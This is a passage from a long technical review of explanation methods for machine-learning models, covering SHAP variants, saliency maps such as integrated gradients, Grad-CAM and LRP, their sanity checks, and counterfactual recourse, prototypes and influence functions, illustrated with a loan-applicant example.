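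The new values are also harder to calculate. The problem is NP-hard even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP values are easy to calculate. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore built a tool, nuSHAP, that combines random orders of the features with a simpler test of sufficiency. The test accepts a set of features as sufficient if every case in a sample that matches the original on those features gets the same prediction. The result depends on the sample, and the researchers concede that it may not fully reflect the model. The risk is greatest when there are many features, since a set can then pass the test merely because no other case in the sample matches.

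In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues compare the top five features from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 data sets, scoring their overlap from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 for iris flowers, which have four features, and 0.00 for images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels. The iris result contradicts their general conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the tools. Low overlap does not show which ranking is better, since the tools measure different things and no users took part. nuSHAP was faster on the digits, at 49 seconds per case compared with 281 for SHAP, but slower on the smallest data sets.

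### What people ask and what the axioms provide

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues had already argued that the marginal and conditional versions of Shapley values each have mathematical problems, and that fixing these requires further assumptions, for example about what causes what. They also argued that the axioms do not match what people want from an explanation. The efficiency axiom matters when players have money to share, but a refused applicant has no obvious reason to want numbers that add up to −0.075. The applicant is more likely to ask why the lender refused them and not someone else, or what they could change.

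Research on databases supports the point about the axioms. In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) study how to divide responsibility for a query's answer among the facts in a database. When they translated the four axioms to databases, only two were clearly desirable, and one of the others made no sense. They conclude that Shapley's uniqueness proof is not a reason to have to use the standard version, because the meaning of the axioms depends on how one turns the problem into a game. They propose scoring each fact by the minimal sets of facts that support the answer, and suggest that a similar score could fix some of SHAP's problems, though it would require more computation.

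Shapley values are easy to misread as advice. The lender's applicant has a value of −0.10 for debt, but paying it off would raise the score by 0.20. The short history has a value of −0.1625, but a long one would raise the score by 0.40. The Shapley values are smaller than these changes because they compare the applicant with an average over people who have the feature and people who do not. The Court of Justice suggested telling customers how much a change in their data would have altered the result, which Shapley values do not show.

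Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly proposed in 2020 that users deliberately choose the comparison group, which can bring the values closer to the applicant's question. If the lender takes the background cases only from the three kinds of applicant it approves, the average score is 0.7. The marginal values are then 0 for income, −0.27 for the short history and −0.13 for the debt. These values better answer "why them and not me?" and assign zero to the irrelevant income without requiring a new game. They are still a poor guide to action. An applicant who took −0.13 as the gain from paying off the debt would expect a score of 0.43 and another refusal, but the score would be 0.5 and the lender would approve the loan.

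## Saliency maps for neural networks

Most saliency maps for neural networks start from gradients, which can score all the input features at once. Computing gradients requires access to the network's internals, so these maps are model-specific. Methods that only query the model, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, need many altered inputs to explain one prediction. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 features, far more than a loan application.

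### Gradient maps

Let f(x) be the network's score for a class such as "dog". A gradient map gives each input number xᵢ the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how fast f rises as xᵢ rises. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all these derivatives in one backward pass through the layers. For an image, the method then combines the derivatives for each pixel's three colour values and displays high results as bright spots. For a text, a list of numbers represents each word, and the derivatives for those numbers are combined into one score for the word.

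The lender's formula also has gradients if its features can take values between 0 and 1. For the refused applicant, they are 0.3 for income, 0.4 for credit history and −0.2 for debt, the same weights that LIME gives with a very narrow kernel. They measure how a small change in each feature would affect the formula's output, not how much the feature's present value contributes to it.

Many methods therefore multiply each gradient by the input value. This gives +0.3 for income, 0 for history and −0.2 for debt. The short history gets zero only because the lender records it as 0. If the form recorded "short history" as 1, the score would be −0.4, even though the applicant and the decision would be the same. In photographs, black usually has the value 0, so black pixels always get zero.

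Gradients also fail when a unit saturates, meaning that its output has stopped responding to its input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The part max(0, …) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, which gives x no importance, even though x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Similarly, if a photograph contains more than enough evidence of a dog, a little more or less fur may not change the score, so the fur will look unimportant.

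### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to average the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline to x. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1. In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points, or up to 1,000 for a translation network.

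The method satisfies several axioms:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature has a non-zero score. A feature that never affects the output has a score of zero.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however they calculate it.
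- *Linearity*: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.
- *Symmetry*: two features that play the same role, and have the same values in the input and the baseline, get equal scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that integrated gradients is the only method of its type with all these properties. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and the method is unique only under different sets of axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that averaging over several paths, as Shapley values do, also satisfies the axioms. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley method splits it equally. They call a preference for either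 result somewhat subjective.

The choice of baseline can matter even more. The refused applicant has a score of 0.3, and integrated gradients explains it differently for each of these baselines:

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Steady income | Short history | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no steady income, short history, no debt | 0.2 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| steady income, long history, no debt | 0.9 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
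| all three features at 0.5 | 0.375 | +0.1875 | −0.1625 | −0.10 | −0.075 |

The last row matches the applicant's Shapley values. All three rows satisfy the axioms, so the axioms cannot determine which comparison the applicant should see. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing with a black image, so a black cat's fur gets a score of zero even if the network recognizes the cat by its colour.

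Integrated gradients has nevertheless helped people find errors. Sundararajan and colleagues found a fault in the design of a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a target, after noticing that atoms with different neighbours received identical scores. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, they found that the name "charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

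### Grad-CAM and occlusion

A map of single pixels can be hard to read. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed a coarser map for convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM combines these grids in four steps:

1. *Keep the feature maps.* Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16, a widely used network, each has 14 by 14 cells.
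2. *Weight each map.* Calculate the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell, and average these gradients over the Z cells of the map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. *Add up the maps.* Calculate L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ) for each cell, which removes negative totals.
4. *Enlarge the result* to the size of the image.

Suppose one filter responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 0.5 for "cat", and another responds to wheels and has a weight of −0.25. A cell with an ear activation of 4 gets 0.5 × 4 = 2. A cell with a wheel activation of 4 gets −0.25 × 4 = −1, which becomes 0.

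In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM marked only the cat for the class "cat" and only the dog for "dog". Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals on the way back through each ReLU, produced nearly the same map for both classes. But each Grad-CAM cell covers about 16 by 16 pixels, so the map is too coarse to show which details of the cat mattered.

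A more serious problem is that using a single weight per feature map can highlight parts of an image that the network doesn't use. If ears in the upper half of an image raise the score, ears in the lower half also get a positive value, even if the network ignores that half. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image. Most Grad-CAM-type methods still gave positive scores to things in that part.

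Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus used in 2014, needs only queries to the model. The researcher covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls. In Selvaraju and colleagues' cat-and-dog example, occlusion gave very similar results to Grad-CAM but was far slower. Covering each cell of a 14 by 14 grid takes 196 queries, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The result depends on the size of the patch and what covers it, and a photograph with a grey square may be unlike anything in the training data. But the drop in the score is a real change in the model's output, while a bright spot on a gradient map may not correspond to one.

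### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide the output itself among the inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works as follows:

1. *Start at the output.* The output unit's relevance is the class score f(x).
2. *Divide the relevance.* Each unit j passes its relevance Rⱼ down to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. Unit i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, its activation times the connecting weight, so Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ.
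3. *Repeat* for each layer until the relevance reaches the pixels or words.

The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer. But when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel out, the denominator is close to zero and the scores become enormous. Two variants reduce this problem:

ε-rule: Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (ε + Σₖ zₖⱼ)] × Rⱼ

αβ-rule: Rᵢ = Σⱼ [α × zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ + β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻] × Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

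The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator. The αβ-rule, in the form given by *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), handles positive contributions (z⁺) and negative ones (z⁻) separately. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2 and receives contributions of 3 and −2.9:

| Rule | Relevance of the positive input | Relevance of the negative input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
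| basic | 60 | −58 | 2 |
| ε = 0.1 | 30 | −29 | 1 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The ε-rule loses half the relevance here, and the αβ-rule greatly exaggerates the difference between the two inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that using different rules in different layers gives more faithful maps than any single rule. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) states that in ReLU networks the basic rule is roughly gradient times input, and the ε-rule gives similar scores. Both rules therefore implicitly use zero as the baseline.

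LRP does not satisfy implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks that both output max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂) when the inputs are not negative. One subtracts the 1 in its last unit, and the other subtracts it from x₁ at the start. For the input (3, 1), both output 1. LRP gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other, while integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. They count this against LRP because training may produce either version by chance. But the two networks compute the result differently, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. Whether the difference is a flaw depends on whether the user wants to understand the calculation or only the output.

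### The sanity checks of 2018

Researchers often judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. In the other they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A useful map should change in both tests.

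When the researchers randomized the network's weights, gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM gave almost the same maps as before. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model.

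Sundararajan and Taly (2018) questioned these tests in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier workshop paper in which Adebayo and colleagues had already reported randomizing the weights. They objected that the paper's comparison ignored the sign of each pixel's score, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against the class. When the signs were kept, the correlation between the original and randomized maps for integrated gradients fell to zero, as Adebayo and colleagues also found in their later paper. The test images were handwritten digits with nearly 80 per cent black pixels, which get a score of zero in any network and so inflate the correlation. Leaving out the black pixels, while still ignoring the signs, lowered the correlation from nearly 1 to about 0.4, which is what two random maps of the same digit would give. The reply explains the high correlations, but maps are usually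 displayed without signs, and a viewer of such a map still cannot tell a trained network from a random one.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of task for failed sanity checks. If a picture contains only one object, a random network's map and a correct map may both highlight it. They joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the one that belonged to a certain group. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network but both photographs for a random one, so the method passed the test.

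Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of pure noise would get an excellent score on the randomization check, because it never resembles the map before randomization. They also found that strongly active units in the lower layers still have a large influence on the output after the upper layers are randomized, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When they blurred the highest-scoring regions, guided backpropagation and LRP did better than gradient maps and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking under randomization. They conclude that the check can show whether a map responds to randomization at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

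Several of these critics helped invent the methods they defended, but anyone can check their arguments about the scoring. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) still lists the randomization test among its metrics, along with a later version that averages over noisy inputs.

### The watermark study of 2026

The sanity checks compared trained networks with random ones. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked the more practical question of whether a map can distinguish a network that relies on an irrelevant mark from one that does not. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the *confounded* version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark near the top. In the *balanced* version, half the images of each class had it. The third version had no watermarks.

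They trained five networks on each of five random divisions of each version, then tested every network on all three. The table shows the average AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat (0.5 is guessing):

| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
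| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded data used the watermark, since their performance fell sharply when it no longer indicated the class. The balanced networks showed no such drop. If saliency maps reveal what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out much more in the maps of the confounded networks than in those of the balanced ones.

Clark and colleagues tested integrated gradients, LRP with the ε-rule and the αβ-rule, gradient SHAP (which uses gradients to approximate Shapley values) and deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. They ran each on every test image with and without the watermark, and calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area:

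RIW = (average absolute score of the watermark's pixels) ÷ (average absolute score of all pixels)

RIW was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent, whatever the network had learned. The next table shows how much of the variation in RIW each factor explained (R², as a percentage). The class column compares only the confounded and balanced networks:

| Method | Watermark present in the test image | Watermark related to the class in training |
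|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 64 | 2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 67 | 3 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 54 | 3 |

An edge detector and the unprocessed image, neither of which involves a network, also gave the watermarked area more weight when the mark was present (R² of 39 and 51 per cent). Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience, or how much something stands out in the image. RIW was significantly higher for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones, but the difference was too small to identify which networks were confounded. Networks trained without watermarks gave them the most importance.

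To find out what kind of salience mattered, they reversed the colour values so that 0 stood for white instead of black, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before. But with gradient SHAP and the ε-rule, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. The same happened with integrated gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. These methods all use zero as a reference point, so a pale mark gets a high score when white is 1 and a low one when white is 0. Deconvolution and the αβ-rule still favoured the watermark, probably because they respond more to its edges.

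A second experiment with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles changed the lightness of whole images. Networks trained on data where lightness indicated the class scored 0.97 on similar images but only 0.64 on balanced ones. Most maps again gave lightness more importance in brighter images and less in darker ones, regardless of training. Deconvolution was the exception, reacting to the changes only for networks that had learned to rely on lightness.

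The study is strong evidence that a bright watermark in a saliency map does not prove that the network relies on it, but this result may not extend to all saliency maps. Like Adebayo and colleagues, Clark and colleagues took absolute values, so a difference in sign would not affect RIW. They did not test plain gradients or Grad-CAM, which had passed the sanity checks, and they used only one type of network and the methods' default settings.

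The small R² for the class also understates the difference somewhat, because the total variation includes the large effect of the watermark's presence. With that effect removed, the relation to the class explains roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the remaining variation. A high score for an uninformative watermark isn't always an error. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images that had them, so the watermark did affect their outputs. A balanced network may also use the watermark as a suppressor variable, subtracting its brightness from the fur underneath. A map that shows this may be faithful to the network and still mislead a developer checking whether the network relies on a shortcut.

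### The watermark on the horses

The best-known success of saliency maps also involves a watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP on a classifier that recognized horses in a standard collection of photographs, in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. The map highlighted a photographer's tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

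Clark and colleagues' result means that the map alone could not have established that the classifier relied on the tag. The map might have highlighted a pale tag on a dark background even if the classifier had learned nothing from it. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The finding therefore stands because of the edits, and the map only suggested where to look. Clark and colleagues did not repeat the original experiment exactly, because the original classifier was an older type that used Fisher vectors, which summarize local image features, rather than a deep network.

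Defenders of the methods do not seem to have published a reply yet. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which appeared two months later, still interprets LRP maps in the traditional way. In its data, smiling faces usually have a bolder watermark than unsmiling ones, and the maps show a bold watermark counting for "smiling" and against "not smiling". These maps keep their signs, so they could be more informative than the absolute values in RIW. Showing this would require comparing them with signed maps from a network trained on faces where the watermark was unrelated to smiling. A developer who only wants to know whether a network relies on a mark does not need the maps, and can instead add the mark to unmarked pictures of every class and count how many predictions change and in which direction.

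## Explaining a decision by a changed case or by similar cases

Researchers edited the pictures to show that the horse classifier relied on a photographer's tag. An edited input can also be the explanation. The lender could tell the refused applicant, "We would have approved your loan if you hadn't had the debt." Other methods explain a decision with real cases, such as typical past applicants or the training examples that most influenced the prediction.

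### The smallest change that reverses a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without the owner having to explain the model's logic. They look for the changed case x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

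Here x is the original case and y′ the desired output. The first term is large if the model's output for x′ misses the target, and the second is large if x′ is far from x. The distance is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical distance of its values from their median. Dividing by it makes a change in dollars comparable with a change in years. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, favours answers that change only a few features.

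The search has four steps:

1. *Start* from random values of x′.
2. *Improve* x′ with the kind of algorithm that trains neural networks, but hold the model's weights fixed and adjust the input.
3. *Increase λ* and repeat until f(x′) is close enough to y′.
4. *Restart* from other random values and keep the best result. The others can serve as alternative explanations.

The choice of distance measure can greatly change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance test score, then asked what changes would give each of five students an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the answers included grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the distance above, the grade averages stayed the same and the test scores changed.

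The search also treated race, recorded as 0 or 1, as an ordinary number and produced values such as 0.3. The researchers therefore ran the search once with race fixed at each permitted value and kept the result closer to the student's original data. For both black students, the counterfactual then raised their test score and changed their race to white, which shows that the network used race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the network ignored it, because a counterfactual describes only some of the features on which the decision depends.

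The lender's formula has the same problem with fractions. With a steady income and a debt, the score is 0.3 + 0.4H, so an unrestricted search would recommend half a long credit history (H = 0.5). If the search can use only 0 and 1, these changes lead to approval:

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| clear the debt | 0.5 | 2 |
| build a long history | 0.7 | 2 |
| both | 0.9 | 4 |

The distances are calculated for equal numbers of all eight kinds of applicant, which gives every feature a MAD of 0.5. If more than half of the applicants had no debt, the MAD for debt would be zero and the formula would divide by zero.

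### Which change to report

Two single changes each reverse the refusal, and they are equally far from the original. If f is the decision (1 for approval), both hit the target exactly, so the method gives no basis for choosing which to report. If f is the score and the target is 0.5, the method selects clearing the debt, but only because the squared term penalizes the long history for raising the score to 0.7, which an applicant would hardly consider a drawback.

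Later methods add requirements that can help with the choice. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, lists the most common ones. Apart from reversing the decision with a small change to few features, a counterfactual should be:

- *Plausible*: the changed case should resemble cases that occur. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) gives an example of advice that fails this test. It told a borrower to be 30 to 59 days late less often, but 60 to 89 days late more often.
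- *Actionable*: the person must be able to make the change, which excludes becoming younger.

These requirements are independent. Someone with the applicant's income and a better credit score may well exist, but the applicant cannot directly change a credit score. According to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), FACE searches for plausible changes by following short paths through regions with many real cases.

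Another response is to offer several different counterfactuals. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reviews methods that do this and argues that it helps when nobody knows what the user needs. Only the refused applicant knows whether they could clear the debt in six months but would need five years to build a long history, or whether the debt is too large to clear at all. Of the ten other counterfactual methods that *ReasonX* compares with its own tool, eight let users set constraints, but only four can search for a diverse set.

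The counterfactual explanation depends heavily on the algorithm. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one applicant from an Australian credit data set and got widely varying explanations. Stefanowski reports that even very similar methods can recommend different changes, and that no method is best on every criterion. His group runs several methods and discards any counterfactual if another is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the rest. If too many remain, the group picks the one closest to an ideal case with the best value on every criterion. This avoids having to ask the applicant, but whoever chooses and scales the criteria then decides what counts as a good option.

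*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) argues for counterfactuals over importance weights, though it acknowledges that most decisions have several counterfactuals. In its case studies, finding short and relevant counterfactuals took much less time than computing the weights. Counterfactuals also show an applicant what a change would achieve, which Shapley values do not.

### Counterfactuals without real cases behind them

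A small change can take a case into a region where the model had no training data. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual "justified" if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case without leaving the region that the model assigns to that class. To find unjustified ones, they drew random points around each test case, out to the distance of the nearest correctly classified training case of another class. They then grouped neighbouring points that the model assigned to that class and checked whether each group connected to any training case.

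| Data | Model | Test cases with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that were unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | random forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons (artificial) | random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston housing | random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston housing | support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| Reoffending | random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

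The third column makes the problem look worse than the fourth because it counts every case with at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. Laugel and colleagues also ran three search methods on the riskiest cases, where more than a quarter of nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the reoffending data, 94 to 98 per cent of the counterfactuals these methods returned were justified, compared with only 63 to 70 per cent on the iris data.

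An unjustified counterfactual correctly describes a change that would reverse the model's decision, but it is a bad basis for advice because no past case provides evidence that a person with the changed features would repay a loan.

Justified counterfactuals can also be unrealistic. The second lender's model gives 0.9 to anyone who started work before age 15, although nobody in its data did. If the lender approves scores of at least 0.5 and refuses a 25-year-old with five years in work, a search could return a 25-year-old with 11 years in work, who would have started at 14. This counterfactual counts as justified if the real 55-year-old with 35 years in work repaid, because a path through approved cases connects the two. The path raises age and years in work by 30 each, then lowers years in work to 35.

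### Actions and their consequences

The basic search also assumes that a person can change one feature while the others stay fixed. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of an applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender requires the salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. The obvious counterfactuals are a balance of $30,000 or a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise of $10,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to the balance, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

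"Recourse" means a way for someone to reverse an unfavourable decision. Causal recourse looks for the cheapest action instead of the closest case:

minimize cost(A) subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

where h is the decision and x_A is the person's situation after action A and its consequences. Calculating x_A requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on its causes. In the example, the equation is balance = 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects the balance. The calculation has three steps:

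1. *Infer what is particular to the person.* U = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500.
2. *Apply the action.* The salary becomes $85,000.
3. *Recalculate the rest.* The balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

Karimi and colleagues compared plain counterfactuals with causal recourse for 50 people whom a model had rated as credit risks. For one 32-year-old man, the plain counterfactual was to wait six years, while the causal recourse was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. On average, actions based on plain counterfactuals required 39 per cent more effort with logistic regression and 65 per cent more with a decision tree. Causal recourse can never require more effort if the causal model is right, so the experiment shows only how large the difference is. That size depends on the researchers' own measure of effort and on causal equations they estimated from the data.

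Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, arguing that they are hard to build and to explain to lay people. Someone checking their records for errors also wants to know how one wrong entry affected the decision while everything else stayed the same. This is a good argument for using plain counterfactuals to contest a decision, but not for using them as advice.

### Changing the score without changing the outcome

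Causal recourse still aims to change the model's decision, but an action can do that without changing the outcome the model is meant to predict. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Taking cough drops might get a visitor in by hiding a symptom, but the visitor would be just as infectious. Similarly, the refused applicant could clear the recorded debt with a private loan from a relative. This would raise the score to 0.5, but the applicant would owe as much as before.

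Their remedy is to choose the cheapest action that makes the real outcome likely:

minimize cost(a) subject to P(Y = 1 after action a) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as repayment, and γ is the required probability. This restricts the advice to causes of the outcome. The researchers simulated four settings, three of which let people fool the model cheaply. In those three, plain counterfactuals and ordinary causal recourse got people accepted, but almost nobody's real outcome improved. For example, they told applicants for programming jobs to add activity to their profiles on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The new method recommended a degree or work experience, which takes more effort but makes applicants better qualified. All these results assume correct causal knowledge, which König and colleagues concede is rarely available.

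Advice based on a counterfactual explanation can be useless even if the model's predictions are perfect. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider two features, where X₂ is unrelated to the outcome Y and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds them, which cancels X₂ and recovers Y. X₂ is a suppressor variable, since it only helps the model remove noise from X₁. Someone following a counterfactual may be advised to raise X₂ by 1. In the real world, this would lower X₁ by 1, so neither the outcome nor the model's prediction would change.

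### Advice that expires

Lenders retrain their models, so an applicant who spends a year following advice may then face a different model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which retraining, even on the same data, invalidated earlier recommendations. In the 2022 simulations, other models of similar accuracy were unlikely to accept people who had followed plain counterfactuals or ordinary causal recourse. Switching models had almost no effect on advice that targeted the real outcome.

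The advice can also cause the model to change. If many applicants clear their recorded debts with private loans, the lender's new data will include many people without a recorded debt who fail to repay. The retrained model will then give less weight to having no recorded debt, and may reject people who followed the advice.

König and colleagues tested this in five artificial settings and one based on real college admissions. They retrained each model on data in which a third of the cases were people who had followed the advice. In the admissions setting, acceptance of these people fell by nearly 80 per cent under plain counterfactuals and ordinary causal recourse. It did not fall in any setting when the advice targeted the outcome. The researchers had made consequences of the outcome easier to change than its causes, so these figures illustrate a possible effect without estimating how often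 it occurs.

Even advice about causes does not guarantee acceptance once the model is retrained. In one constructed example, the model refuses only people with little drive, and they respond by earning a degree. People with a degree are then more likely than before to have little drive, and so less likely to be qualified. If a fifth of the new data comes from people who responded this way, the retrained model refuses everyone with their new profile.

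In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose designing the model and the advice together. Their algorithm predicts how people will respond to a scoring rule, retrains the rule on the predicted data, and repeats this until the rule stops changing. They prove that the process converges if people's responses are not too strong. In tests on real and partly simulated credit data, they report that it reduces the incentive to game the model. The method covers only linear scores, and it assumes the lender knows what causes what and that everyone follows the advice.

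### Prototypes and criticisms

A real approved applicant avoids some of these problems as a point of comparison, since such a person certainly exists, although the lender would have to protect that customer's privacy. Prototypes are real cases that represent a larger group. In *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (2016), Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo argued that people also need "criticisms", cases that the prototypes represent badly. Their method selects prototypes whose distribution is as close as possible to that of all the data. It then looks for criticisms where the absolute value of this function is largest:

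w(x) = (average similarity of x to all cases) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

Suppose a lender has refused ten people. Six had no steady income, a short history and no debt. Three, like the applicant, had a steady income, a short history and a debt. One had no steady income, a long history and a debt. Let similarity be 1 for identical cases and 0 otherwise. The best single prototype comes from the group of six. A criticism should show the reader something new, so it can't come from the same group, whose members are all identical to the prototype. For the group of three, w is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, and for the last person it is 0.1, so the criticism comes from the group of three. A reader who saw only the prototype might conclude that the lender refuses people because they lack a steady income, but the criticism shows that it also refuses some people who have one.

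These cases describe the data more than the model. All the example shows about the model is whom it refused, and the reader has to work out what those people have in common.

Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of how networks recognized animals in photographs. ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a picture with learned prototypes, received 1,045 points, compared with 763 for a concept-based method and 643 for a method based on random masking. The survey is weak evidence that people find the prototypes themselves helpful, because it measured preference rather than understanding and the researchers had converted all the explanations to highlighted regions in one format.

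### Influence functions

A prototype may have had no special effect on the model. The direct way to measure the effect of a training case z is to remove it, train the model again and compare the predictions, but this takes a training run for every case. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted a technique from statistics to estimate the result without retraining, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). For a prediction f(x), the estimate is

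change in f(x) after removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where n is the number of training cases. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how the model's error on z depends on its parameters, and therefore how z pulled on them during training. The Hessian H contains the second derivatives of the average training error. Its inverse converts the loss of that pull into a shift in the parameters, and ∇f(x) converts the shift into a change in the prediction.

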